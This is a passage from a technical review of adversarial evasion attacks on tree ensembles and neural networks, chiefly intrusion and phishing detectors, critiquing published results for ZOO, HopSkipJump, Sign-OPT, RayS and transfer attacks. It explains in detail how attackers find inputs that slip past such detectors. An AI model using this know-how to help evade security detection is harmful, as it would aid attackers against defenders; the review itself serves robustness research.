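They describe the HIKARI-2021 results, with RI values of 0.438 and 0.492, as near-random classification. But an attack that evades the model on every input drives accuracy below chance to zero, as nearly happened on UNSW-NB15. On balanced data, accuracy near 0.5 could mean that the attack fools the model on almost all malicious flows and almost no harmless ones, or the reverse. Results for each class would distinguish these two outcomes, which are opposite for a defender.

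Rajhans and Khawarey also retrained the ensembles with altered copies of training inputs, which they made with Square Attack at the full budget of 0.30. The copies equalled 25% of the original training set. XGBoost's RI on the phishing data rose from 0.372 to 0.755 under Square Attack, at a cost of 0.001 in clean accuracy. The forest's RI on UNSW-NB15 rose from 0.184 to 0.340, but its accuracy at the largest budget was still only 0.07. On the phishing data, retraining made the forest slightly worse, from 0.769 to 0.720. (The starting values differ a little from those in the table because they come from a separate run.)

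After retraining, XGBoost's RI on UNSW-NB15 rose by 0.075 under Square Attack, 0.045 under ZOO and 0.081 under HopSkipJump. This is some evidence that retraining against one attack may do more than teach a model to resist that attack. But none of these three attacks is an exact search, so they can't show whether the decision boundary moved.

The researchers also measured how stable the models' explanations were. They used SHAP values, which divide a prediction into contributions from each feature, and tracked how early these values drifted as the budget grew. Under ZOO, XGBoost's explanations drifted earlier than the forest's on all four datasets, even though its labels hardly changed. The order was less consistent across seeds, and it reversed on HIKARI-2021 under Square Attack. Their stability score divides each model's drift by its own maximum, so it shows when the drift happened but not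 how large it was.

### Does ZOO have to fail on boosted trees?

Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that ZOO's failure is "intrinsic to the piecewise-constant prediction surface" of XGBoost. To test whether ZOO needed more queries, they varied the share of features for which it estimated a slope from 12% to 100% in one test, and the number of steps from 20 to 200 in another. On the phishing data, XGBoost's RI stayed at 0.970 in the first test and at 0.920 in the second. The second test used 50 inputs, and 0.920 is 46 out of 50, so ZOO may not have changed any labels.

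Rajhans and Khawarey do not state the width of their finite differences and did not vary it, although it is the setting that matters most on a step function. If the width is too small to cross a threshold, every estimated slope is zero and the attack stays at the same point, however many slopes it estimates or steps it takes. One would expect flat results from a badly chosen width, so these tests can't show that ZOO would fail at every width.

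They also used forward differences instead of the two-sided ones Chen and colleagues used, and replaced Adam with a step based on the slope's sign. Their results therefore apply to a simplified version of ZOO that can't detect thresholds below the input.

Other results from the same study are evidence against the idea that ZOO inherently fails on tree ensembles. On UNSW-NB15, XGBoost's RI fell from 0.964 to 0.852 as ZOO estimated more slopes. In the same test on the phishing data, the random forest's RI fell only from 0.957 to 0.926, which Rajhans and Khawarey took as a sign that ZOO works on forests. ZOO also had some success against the retrained XGBoost model for phishing, whose RI under ZOO was 0.928, down from 0.977 before retraining. They attribute this to a smoother surface, but the retrained model still consists of flat boxes. Retraining changed the positions of the thresholds and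 the values in the boxes.

The number of thresholds may also explain why ZOO did better against forests. Rajhans and Khawarey credit the smoothing effect of averaging many trees, but boosting similarly adds many trees together. Their forests also had deeper trees, and a tree of depth 12 can have up to 4,095 splits, compared with 63 at depth 6. More splits put more thresholds within reach of a small change, and they didn't separate this effect from that of averaging.

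Rajhans and Khawarey suggest, more tentatively, that ZOO works better on forests with fewer features. They cite an RI of 0.679 on NF-ToN-IoT, which has 10 features, and 0.949 on UNSW-NB15, which has 43. However, their main table gives 0.806 for UNSW-NB15, and a second table gives 0.809. HIKARI-2021 has the most features of the datasets, yet its forest had the lowest RI under ZOO, 0.654.

The phishing result may have a more specific cause. Rajhans and Khawarey describe the phishing dataset's 48 features as binary or ternary. After rescaling to a standard deviation of 1, the two values of a binary feature are at least 2 apart, and neighbouring values of an evenly spaced ternary feature are at least 1 apart. A threshold halfway between neighbouring values would then be at least 0.5 from any input, so no attack with a budget of 0.30 could cross it. Yet Square Attack reduced XGBoost's RI to 0.362.

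One explanation is that some of the features take many values, as the researchers indicate elsewhere in the paper. Another is that XGBoost's histogram method, the default in recent versions, places thresholds at values that occur in the training data rather than halfway between them. An input equal to the threshold takes the upper branch, so lowering such a feature by any amount crosses the threshold, while raising it does not. Square Attack tries both directions and would find the jump. A forward difference would return zero at any width, as it does on the three trees. Random forests in the scikit-learn library place thresholds halfway, which could also help explain why the forest held up better on this dataset. Replacing the forward difference with a two-sided one would test this.

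General-purpose software often sets a much larger width than the original paper. Holistic AI's *holisticai.robustness.attackers.ZooAttack* has a default of 0.2, 2,000 times Chen and colleagues' value. The open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has examples of ZOO attacks on several kinds of tree model, including the bagged trees in *Adversarial-Robustness-Toolbox for scikit-learn DecisionTreeClassifier*.

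With a width of 0.25, the toolbox's version of ZOO reduced the accuracy of a ten-tree random forest that classified handwritten digits from 1.00 to 0.285 on the 200 training images and from 0.595 to 0.350 on 200 test images. This shows that estimated slopes can be useful against a model made of flat steps. The result is weak evidence about the XGBoost models, though, because the forest was small and inaccurate, the attack had no fixed L∞ budget, and random noise of the same size might have caused some of the same errors.

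The claim that ZOO must fail on boosted trees is still unproven. A fair test would run ZOO on Rajhans and Khawarey's XGBoost models with two-sided differences at several widths, up to the full budget. Their explanation would be much stronger if the RI stayed near 0.98 on the phishing data, but a drop towards Square Attack's 0.362 would mean that the settings had caused ZOO's failure.

### No query attacks on the network

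These results don't show whether tree ensembles are more robust than networks, because the study tested its network only against gradient attacks. Rajhans and Khawarey's claim that white-box attacks are "strictly stronger" when a model's gradients are available holds only for the best possible white-box attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the black-box Square Attack could outperform gradient-based white-box attacks on standard image benchmarks.

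On the phishing data, the network's lowest RI in Rajhans and Khawarey's main results was 0.610, under FGSM, while XGBoost's was 0.362, under Square Attack. This gap doesn't establish that the network is more robust, because Square Attack might have lowered the network's RI too, and the network's accuracy was only 0.857 before any attack. They did not test the network on NF-ToN-IoT or HIKARI-2021, because its white-box attacks would have taken too long on their hardware. Square Attack would have taken much less computation. At 150 queries for each of 300 inputs and ten budgets, it needs at most 450,000 predictions per dataset, from a network with two small hidden layers.

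## Query attacks that use only the predicted label

When an attacker sees only the predicted label, a neural network's output is piecewise constant, like a tree ensemble's. Most small changes to the input leave the label the same, so the attacker learns nothing until the input crosses the decision boundary. Decision-based attacks therefore search along the boundary. They start from an input that already evades the model, however different it is from the original, and bring it closer to the original while checking that it still evades.

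These attacks use neither gradients nor scores, so gradient masking doesn't stop them, and neither does the piecewise-constant output of a tree ensemble. But they depend on the shape of the decision boundary, which differs between neural networks and tree ensembles.

### Binary search and the Boundary Attack

Suppose an attacker facing the three-tree example knows that the model doesn't flag (0.10, 0.10). The original input is (0.50, 0.50), and the midpoint between the two, (0.30, 0.30), also evades. The next midpoint, (0.40, 0.40), evades too, but (0.45, 0.45) doesn't. The search converges to (0.42, 0.42), where x2 meets the second tree's threshold. Each query halves the remaining gap, so ten queries shrink it to about a thousandth of its original length. If the line crosses the boundary several times, the search may end at a crossing that isn't the closest to the original.

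The point (0.42, 0.42) is already optimal in L∞, at 0.08. In L2 it is 0.113 from the original, and the minimum is 0.094, so an L2 attacker has to move along the boundary to improve. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which does this with a random walk:

1. Take a random step sideways, staying at the same distance from the original.
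2. If the new point still evades, take a small step towards the original.
3. Keep the result if it evades, and otherwise go back.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of a sideways step, about half of those steps should produce an input that still evades the model. The attack shortens the sideways steps when far fewer than half succeed and lengthens them when half or more do. It stops when the steps towards the original input have shrunk close to zero.

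On image networks, the attack found changes about as small as those from gradient attacks. It also worked on networks trained with defensive distillation, which masks gradients and made FGSM fail. But it used an average of 1.2 million predictions per image on the ResNet-50 image classifier, while Carlini–Wagner used 16,000 predictions and 16,000 gradient computations.

A tree ensemble's boundary consists of flat faces that meet at corners, which can trap the walk. At (0.30, 0.50), the attacker has lowered x1 alone and is 0.20 from the original. Any short sideways step puts x1 back above 0.30, where the trees flag the input. The attack then shortens its steps, but only a step of at least 0.08 would reach the other evading region, where x1 is at most 0.45 and x2 is at most 0.42. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the same trap with three trees of their own, where the walk must move away from the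 original before it can get closer.

### Distance as a function of direction

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, turned the problem into one that ordinary optimisation methods can handle. Their attack, OPT, searches for the direction θ with the smallest g(θ), the distance from the original input to the first evading input in that direction. The attacker can measure g using only labels, by trying points at regular intervals along the direction until one evades, then using binary search to find exactly where the label changes.

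In the examples with two features, these are the L2 distances in several directions:

| Direction from (0.50, 0.50) | Three trees | One neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Lower x1 only | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Lower x1 by 5 for every 2 in x2 | 0.215 | 0.154 |
| Lower both equally | 0.113 | 0.141 |
| Lower x1 by 5 for every 8 in x2 | 0.094 | 0.145 |
| Lower x1 by 1 for every 4 in x2 | 0.206 | 0.165 |
| Lower x2 only | never evades | 0.200 |

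For the neuron, the distance has one minimum, and an attacker who keeps turning towards shorter distances will find it. For the trees, the same search can stop at the larger of two minima. An attacker who starts by lowering mostly x1 ends at the one in the first row, at a distance of 0.200, which is more than twice the true minimum. If the features have no upper or lower limits, this happens from 62% of the starting directions that reach an evading input. Lowering x2 alone never reaches one, so an attacker who starts in that direction has no distance to improve on.

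OPT estimates the slope of g by changing the direction slightly and measuring the distance again, much as ZOO estimates the slope of a score. It averages 20 such estimates before each move. Cheng and colleagues prove that the method converges if g is smooth. They also argue that g is usually continuous even for boosted trees, and illustrate this with a two-feature model.

But a small change in direction can sometimes change the distance a lot. The three trees also flag the input (0.50, 0.40). From there, lowering x1 by 5 units for every 2 added to x2 leads to the corner at (0.45, 0.42), which evades at a distance of 0.054. A slightly steeper path passes above the corner and doesn't evade until x1 reaches 0.30, about 0.215 away, which is four times as far. A network's curved boundary can cause the same kind of jump where a path just grazes it, but an ensemble with thousands of boxes has many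 more corners where this can happen.

OPT needs many queries because each measurement of g takes tens of them. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, noticed that the attacker often needs to know only whether a new direction is better, which takes one query. The attacker goes the current distance in the new direction and checks the label. If the input evades, the boundary in that direction is at least as close. Sign-OPT tries many random changes of direction, adds up the helpful ones, subtracts the unhelpful ones and uses the result to update its direction. On image networks it needed between a tenth and a fifth as many queries as earlier attacks.

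Using fewer queries doesn't help with local minima. When the attacker is lowering only x1 in the three-tree example, every slightly different direction fails the check, so the random changes all count as unhelpful and their sum is mostly noise.

### Estimating the normal with HopSkipJump

HopSkipJump, from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, goes back to moving a point along the boundary, but it also learns from the steps that fail. It estimates the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. Each round works as follows:

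1. Use binary search to bring the current evading point to the boundary.
2. Send random probes u₁ to u_B, all a small distance δ away, and compute

$$v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b,$$

where φ is 1 if the probe evades and −1 if it doesn't.

3. Move along v, away from the boundary and into the evading region, and halve the step until the new point evades.

The next binary search moves the point back towards the original and usually finds a boundary point closer to the original than the last one. In practice the attack also subtracts the average of the φ values from each value, which makes the estimate less noisy when most probes get the same answer.

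Chen and colleagues' proofs assume a smooth score, so they don't cover trees. Their estimate of the boundary's normal still works on any flat face, because the labels near the face are the same as for a linear model. However, the step that follows may not reduce the distance. The point (0.30, 0.50) lies on both the neuron's boundary and the trees'. On the neuron, the normal points towards lower values of both features, and one round cuts the L2 distance from 0.200 to 0.153, close to the minimum of 0.141. On the trees, very short probes give a normal that points towards lower x1 only, so the attack moves left, searches back along the same line and returns to (0.30, 0.50).

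Longer probes could reach the second evading region. HopSkipJump sets their length to roughly the current distance divided by the number of features. Here that is 0.10, which is long enough. For a digit image with 784 pixels, a distance of 1 gives probes of length 0.0013. This is less than the gap of 1/255 between neighbouring brightness levels, so the probes usually cross only the face that the point is already touching.

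The L∞ version has an additional problem on trees. Each face of the boundary depends on only one feature, so the other components of v are noise around zero. Because the L∞ version uses only the sign of each component, it still shifts all the other features by the full step.

### Searching sign patterns with RayS

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) presents an L∞ attack that doesn't estimate gradients. The attack considers only directions that change every feature by the same amount, up or down. It flips the sign of the change to one feature, or to a block of features, and checks whether the input still evades at the shortest distance found so far. If it doesn't, the new direction can't be better, and the attack moves on after a single query. If it does, a binary search finds the new distance.

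RayS works well on the three trees. It starts by raising both features, which does not evade at any distance. Lowering x1 instead evades at a distance of 0.20. Lowering x2 as well gives the point (0.30, 0.30) at that distance, which also evades, and binary search then reduces the distance to the true minimum of 0.08.

Chen and Gu prove only that RayS stops where no single flip helps. In the earlier 20-feature example, RayS would stop at the distant edge, because reaching the nearest evading input takes nine more flips, and none of them helps without the others.

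With up to 10,000 queries and an L∞ budget of 0.05, RayS evaded ResNet-50 on 99.8% of images, compared with 36.0% for Sign-OPT, 19.9% for HopSkipJump and 14.2% for OPT. Chen and Gu point out that Sign-OPT was built for L2, which partly explains its poor results. A network trained to resist attacks had a robust accuracy of 76.8% under HopSkipJump, 54.0% under RayS and 50.6% under white-box PGD, so weak decision-based attacks also make networks look more robust than they are. On three other defended networks, RayS beat PGD, by as much as 28 percentage points.

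The tests covered only image networks. On tabular data, the blocks would be arbitrary groups of features, as Square Attack's squares would be. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) proposes a faster version of ray search.

### Tests on boosted trees and tabular data

Cheng and colleagues (2018) ran OPT against boosted models as well as networks. They built the boosted models with LightGBM, one for particle-physics data and one for the ten MNIST digits. The table gives the average L2 change at three stopping points, with the average number of queries in brackets. The last column shows the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack for comparison.

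| Model and data | Short run | Medium run | Long run | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, particle physics | 0.346 (4,229) | 0.218 (11,139) | 0.170 (29,598) | not applicable |
| Boosted trees, digits | 0.611 (5,125) | 0.558 (11,858) | 0.551 (32,230) | not applicable |
| Network, digits | 1.188 (22,940) | 1.049 (51,683) | 1.011 (126,486) | 0.992 |
| Network, small photographs | 0.205 (40,941) | 0.163 (77,327) | 0.145 (133,662) | 0.101 |
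| Network, ImageNet | 6.980 (71,100) | 4.710 (127,086) | 3.112 (237,342) | 1.937 |

On the digits, evading the trees took about half as large a change and about a quarter as many queries as evading the network. Both distances are upper bounds on the smallest change that works, so they don't prove that the trees' boundary was closer. But neither a longer attack on the network nor a white-box one found a change nearly as small as the trees' 0.551. The comparison assumes that both models used the same pixel scale. Cheng and colleagues say they were the first to uncover this weakness in boosted trees, but Kantchelian and colleagues had shown it in 2016.

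The long run on the boosted digits model used nearly three times as many queries as the medium run but reduced the average change by only 1%. For a different boosted model of the same ten digits, Zhang and colleagues computed the exact minimum changes, which averaged 0.043, far below OPT's average. The two models may differ in robustness, but a gap this large suggests that OPT had stalled in local minima rather than nearly reached the true minimum.

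Recent tests on tabular data have no exact distances to check against. For example, Rajhans and Khawarey's HopSkipJump results can only be compared with Square Attack's, which were always lower.

In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against an older decision-based attack that searches along chosen feature directions. The defence trains several models on different sets of features and picks some at random to answer each query. On 600 synthetic records with ten features, the attack succeeded 32.5% of the time against this defence, compared with 100% against a single support vector machine.

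Random answers should disrupt a binary search, which relies on getting the same label each time. Yet when the researchers switched off the random selection, the success rate rose only to 35.6%, so most of the improvement must have come from something else. The attack was designed for classifiers with a convex region for one class, and it may have worked poorly against the ensemble's more complicated boundary. The researchers name only one type of model, the support vector machine, so the experiment isn't evidence about trees.

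### Comparison with the exact minimum

Zhang and colleagues measured how far decision-based attacks fall short on trees. They attacked an ordinarily trained XGBoost model of the ten digits, with 200 trees per class, and compared the average L∞ change with the exact minimum from Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program:

| Method | What it uses | Average change | Relative to exact | Seconds per input |
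|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program | The trees | 0.014 | 1 | 375 |
| Leaf Tuple | The trees | 0.029 | 2.07 | 0.24 |
| Cube | Scores | 0.056 | 4 | 4.42 |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 0.117 | 8.36 | 1.8 or 28.7 |
| Sign-OPT | Labels | 0.195 | 13.93 | 3.70 |

The paper gives both times for HopSkipJump and notes that its running time fluctuated. On average, the exact attack had to shift pixels by at most about 4 brightness levels out of 255, while Sign-OPT shifted them by up to 50. With a maximum budget of 0.30, the exact distances imply a Robustness Index of at most 0.05 for this model, while HopSkipJump's distances could give a value as high as 0.39.

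The ratios are approximate because they come from rounded averages, and the average for the exact method covers 50 images while the others cover 500. The decision-based attacks also started from one evading input each, whereas Leaf Tuple and Cube started from 20. Starting from more inputs can produce smaller changes but requires proportionally more queries.

HopSkipJump had a reasonable query budget, so that doesn't explain its failure either. Zhang and colleagues don't give the total, but they say it used between 100 and 632 queries per round. Its batches start at 100 probes and grow with the square root of the round number, so 632 corresponds to round 40, or about 17,000 probes per image in total. The choice of norm doesn't explain the gap either. In L2, the norm Sign-OPT was designed for, Sign-OPT's average change was 28 times the exact minimum and HopSkipJump's was 34 times.

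The same experiments on other datasets gave very different ratios. These are the average L∞ changes divided by the exact average:

| Data | HopSkipJump, ordinary trees | Sign-OPT, ordinary trees | HopSkipJump, robust trees | Sign-OPT, robust trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Diabetes | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Forest cover | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Particle physics | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
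| Clothing images | 5.0 | 11.9 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Ten digits | 8.4 | 13.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Web spam | 29 | 16 | 2.9 | 3.1 |

A decision-based attack can therefore overstate a tree ensemble's average evasion distance by a factor of anywhere from barely above 1 to nearly 30. For ordinary trees, the ratios are worst on the datasets with the most features. This fits the problem of short probes, but the datasets also differ in other ways. Each ratio applies only to one model and one query budget. On a network for small photographs, Chen and colleagues found that HopSkipJump's median L∞ change fell from 0.023 after 1,000 queries to 0.005 after 20,000, so a researcher who stopped at 1,000 would have reported a distance more than four times as large.

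This also means that dividing a decision-based result by 8 or 14 does not correct it. On the ten digits, robust training increased the exact distance 19-fold. Sign-OPT would have shown only a 2.6-fold increase, because it overstated the distance much more for the ordinary model than for the robust one.

HopSkipJump's results can also make a tree ensemble look as hard to evade as a network when it is probably much easier. The attack's average L2 change was 1.45 on the boosted digits model, and its median after 20,000 queries was 1.48 on a digits network. But the exact minimum change for the trees averages 0.043, while Carlini–Wagner, with full access to a similar network, needed an average change of 0.99. The network's true minimum could be smaller than that, but it would have to be about 23 times smaller to match the trees'.

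## Attacks built on one model and used against another

Query attacks can take thousands of queries to alter a single input. A transfer attack may take only one, because the attacker does the searching on a surrogate:

1. Obtain or train a surrogate for the same task.
2. Attack the surrogate, usually with gradients.
3. Send the resulting input to the target.

If the surrogate is a neural network, the attacker can use its gradients even when the target is a tree ensemble. But those gradients come from the surrogate, so the attack works only if the two models have similar weaknesses.

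Some attackers train the surrogate on their own data. They need labelled examples with the same features the target uses, but the defender sees nothing until the adversarial input arrives. Others send inputs to the target and train the surrogate on its answers. The defender might notice these queries, but the surrogate learns to imitate the target's errors, and the attacker can reuse it for any number of inputs.

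### Transfer on the two-feature example

Suppose the attacker uses the single neuron as a surrogate for the three trees. Starting from (0.50, 0.50), FGSM lowers both features by the full budget:

| Budget | Altered input | Neuron's score | Trees' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | (0.44, 0.44) | 0.32 | +1 |
| 0.08 | (0.42, 0.42) | 0.16 | −1 |
| 0.10 | (0.40, 0.40) | 0 | −1 |

Both models flag an input when its score is above 0. With a change of size 0.06, the altered input evades neither model, and with a change of 0.10 it evades both. With a change of 0.08, it evades the trees but not the surrogate, so an attacker who increases the change until the input evades the surrogate makes a larger change than is needed to evade the trees.

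The attack works because lowering both features helps against both models. If the second tree instead returns +1 when x2 is at most 0.58 and −1 otherwise, the nearest evading input is still just over 0.08 away, but reaching it means raising x2. FGSM on the neuron lowers x2, so the trees flag the altered input at every budget below 0.20.

### Why attacks transfer, and why they fail

The same changes often work against different models built for the same task, perhaps because the models pick up the same patterns. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, cites a 2019 hypothesis that datasets contain "non-robust" features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a small change can alter. Any model that relies on such a pattern shares the weakness, even if it has a different architecture and was trained on a different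 sample of data.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tried to measure how much the adversarial inputs of different models overlap. They estimated that these inputs span a space of about 25 dimensions, so an attacker has many independent directions to try. Two models shared a significant fraction of this space, and spaces with more dimensions were more likely to intersect.

*Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that attacks don't always transfer and that the reasons they do are still poorly understood. Trees add another obstacle, since a tree's output changes only when a perturbation crosses a threshold in a feature the tree uses. The choice of attack also matters. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimizes the change needed to fool the surrogate, so that change may not fool a target whose decision boundary is slightly farther away.

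Detectors with two classes are easier targets than image classifiers with many. According to the 2020 survey, inputs that cause any error transfer readily between large image models, but inputs designed to produce one particular wrong label rarely do. With two classes, each input has only one possible wrong label, so any error produces that label.

### The 2016 transfer table

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested transfer between five kinds of model on the ten MNIST digits. The models were a network, a logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a single decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image. They built altered images on each model and recorded how many each target misclassified:

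| Target | Lowest rate, by source | Highest rate, by source |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 47.20% | 89.29% |
| Network | 0.82% | 38.27% |

The tree misclassified at least 47.20% of the adversarial images made using the network, while the network misclassified at most 38.27% of those made using the tree. The tree also misclassified 87.42% of the images made using the logistic regression model.

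The two directions of transfer are not comparable, though. On the network, Papernot and colleagues used FGSM with a budget of 0.25 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, which gave an average L1 change of 11.5%. Their attack on the tree changes only the features needed to move an image into a nearby leaf with a different label. Its average L1 change was 1.05%, about a tenth as large. A change that small, chosen to cross one tree's thresholds, was unlikely to fool a network.

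The high rates against the tree are also hard to interpret. They include images that the tree misclassified before any attack, and the experiment had no control with random changes of the same size. A shift of up to 0.25 in every pixel can cross many thresholds regardless of direction. The target was a single tree, so the table gives no direct evidence about random forests or XGBoost.

Papernot and colleagues then trained surrogates on labels from the target, starting with 100 images. In each round, they queried the target, trained the surrogate, and used the surrogate's gradients to make a shifted copy of every image for the next round. The shifts tended to move images towards the surrogate's decision boundary, where new labels are most informative. Doubling the set each time would take 102,400 queries over ten rounds, so they also tried adding only a random selection of new images after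 the first few rounds, which cut the total to 3,600.

The best network surrogates matched the target's predictions on 84–89% of test images for four of the five model types, but on only about 63% for the decision tree. The tree was still the easiest target in the transfer table, where the surrogates had learned from ordinary training data. An attacker may therefore not need a close copy of a tree to fool it, at least with a large budget.

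The same paper reports attacks on digit classifiers that Amazon and Google had trained and hosted. The attacks used 800 queries, a logistic-regression surrogate and an FGSM budget of 0.3. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the altered images, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. Amazon's documentation said its model was also a logistic regression, and Google didn't disclose its method, so neither result is evidence about tree ensembles.

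### A random forest at 26.8% accuracy

In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (June 2026), Raj, Bastian and colleagues reported a much larger effect, with a random forest's accuracy falling from 99.98% to 26.8% under "FGSM" at a budget of 0.01. They concluded that the threshold splits that make forests accurate also make them fragile, and recommended neural networks instead.

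A forest has no gradient for FGSM to use, so this was a transfer attack. Raj and colleagues built the inputs on a network, which they call a CNN although they describe six fully connected layers, and gave the same inputs to the forest. These are the accuracies on 246,283 test flows from 12 classes of traffic:

| Attack on the network | Budget | Network | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.1% | 99.98% |
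| FGSM | 0.01 | 95.5% | 26.8% |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 56.1% | 26.6% |
| FGSM | 0.10 | 49.5% | 26.6% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 85.4% | 26.9% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 45.3% | 26.6% |
| PGD | 0.10 | 28.7% | 28.0% |

At a budget of 0.01, FGSM's inputs fooled the network on only 4.5% of flows but the forest on 73.2%. At least 68.7% of the inputs therefore fooled the forest without fooling the network the attacker used to build them. This isn't transfer in the usual sense, where inputs that fool one model also fool another.

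The forest's accuracy also barely changes as the budget grows. Benign traffic makes up 26.9% of the test set, so a model that labelled every flow benign would have an accuracy of 26.9% and a weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.114. The forest's F1 scores were between 0.112 and 0.139, which suggests that almost every altered flow received the same label. But Raj and colleagues write that the forest's benign classification "essentially failed completely", which is inconsistent with that interpretation. A table of predicted labels would show which is correct.

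One possible cause is the scale of the features. Raj and colleagues rescaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1, so their budget of 0.01 is 1% of a standard deviation, not 1% of the feature range as they describe it. This can be a large change for a feature with extreme values. Suppose 99 of 100 flows have up to 10 packets and the last has 100,000. The standard deviation is then about 10,000, and a budget of 0.01 allows a change of about 100 packets, ten times the range of the other 99 flows. A forest can place several thresholds within that range, while a smooth network would hardly distinguish those 99 flows on this feature.

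The features also included the flow's identifier and timestamp. If the forest had learned when each attack happened in the recording, shifting the timestamp could disrupt its predictions, although a real attacker couldn't choose a time in the past. The experiment may also have prepared inputs differently for the two models, which could also send every flow to the same few leaves. Passing unaltered flows through the attack code to the forest would test for this.

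If the experiment ran correctly, it shows that most flows had an evading input within 0.01 standard deviations when the attacker could change any feature. A successful transfer proves this regardless of how the attacker found the input. The experiment doesn't show that the network's gradients were useful or that threshold splits caused the collapse. Random noise of the same size would be the obvious control. Raj and colleagues describe such a test and rate the forest unsuitable for shifting data, but they don't report the forest's accuracy under noise.

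They also report a robustness measure they call CLEVER, which they compute as the average distance between test flows of the same class. That calculation doesn't involve a model, so it can't help compare forests with networks.

Such a collapse isn't inevitable. The forest in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* provably kept detecting nearly all attack traffic, though the attacker faced stricter rules.

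### Eight attacks on one network

In September 2026, *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* compared how well 15 intrusion detectors withstood transferred attacks. It built eight attacks on a neural network and used them against the other detectors. Two of the eight, ZOO and HopSkipJump, normally query their target, but here they queried only that network. All features ranged from 0 to 1, but the paper doesn't state how much each attack could change them.

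Its Robustness Index, unrelated to that of Rajhans and Khawarey, is

$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{\mathrm{BA} + \mathrm{F1} - \mathrm{ASR} + 1}{3},$$

where BA is the average of the detection rates for the two classes, and F1 is the average of their F1 scores. ASR is the share of altered attack flows that the detector calls normal, including any that it would have missed anyway. On the paper's test set, a useless detector that flagged all traffic would have an RI of 0.58, because no attack would evade it. The average for the 15 detectors was 0.68.

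Recall, the share of attack traffic that a detector catches, is more informative. The paper gives it for unaltered attacks alone and for a set that mixes 230,879 unaltered flows with 205,224 altered ones. The last column below is a calculation from those figures, accurate to about 0.02:

| Detector | Recall, unaltered | Recall, mixed | Implied ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate network | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
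| Random forest | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| XGBoost | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Second network | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| LightGBM | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

The same calculation gives an average ASR of 0.56 across all 15 detectors. This matches the body of the paper but not its abstract, where the figure is 0.41.

The ranking of the models by ASR doesn't follow model type. The attacks fooled the forest and XGBoost more often than they fooled the second network, but they fooled LightGBM least often. The ASR was twice as high on XGBoost as on LightGBM, even though both are boosted trees.

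PGD, FGSM and DeepFool transferred best, with median success rates between 0.82 and 0.88. The L2 version of Carlini–Wagner averaged 0.47, which fits the idea that a change just large enough to cross one model's decision boundary may not cross another's. But DeepFool also aims for small changes, and it transferred well. Without perturbation budgets or distances, it is impossible to tell whether the successful attacks chose better directions or made larger changes.

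The paper's best defence, an ensemble of LightGBM models trained to recognise altered traffic as a third class, reduced the attacks' average success rate to 0.03. The training and test inputs came from the same eight attacks on the same surrogate, and a separate classifier could identify the attack with 97% accuracy, so the attacks evidently left recognisable traces. Nobody attacked the defended model directly or built new inputs on a surrogate for it. The result shows that the defence catches inputs from attacks it was trained on, which is much easier than resisting an attacker who adapts.

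### Query and transfer attacks on the same tree ensembles

*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni et al., 2024) compares the two strategies on XGBoost, LightGBM, a random forest and another gradient-boosted model. The surrogate was a neural network trained on the attacker's own data, which was as plentiful as the target's and came from the same distribution, so the attacker had better data than a real one is likely to have.

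The transfer attack changed a few features at a time until the surrogate failed. It chose them either at random or by their importance in a separate tree ensemble. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the four targets, in per cent:

| Data | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump | Transfer, random features | Transfer, important features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Twitter users | 100 | 100 | 3–14 | 20–86 |
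| Intensive-care patients | 99–100 | 98–99 | 8–21 | 16–49 |
| Video quality | 66–83 | 50–68 | 50 | 50–51 |

The query attacks' high success rates are less impressive because both attacks start from an input that already evades, and Itzhakev and colleagues set no limit on the size of the final change. On the Twitter data, the query attacks changed about 103 features per record, compared with about 7 for the transfer attacks.

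In the video results, every transfer attack succeeded about 50% of the time. Half of the attacked records came from each class, so the attacks may have worked on almost all records of one class and almost none of the other.

Transfer attacks needed one query per record. The Boundary Attack averaged about 300 queries on the Twitter data and 60,000 on the video data, and HopSkipJump often needed about 120,000. Itzhakev and colleagues report that altering one record took an average of 518 seconds with query attacks and 244 seconds with transfer. Training models took 240 of those 244 seconds, but the attacker does this only once. Each further record takes about 3 seconds, so altering 1,000 records would take less than an hour with transfer, compared with six days with query attacks.

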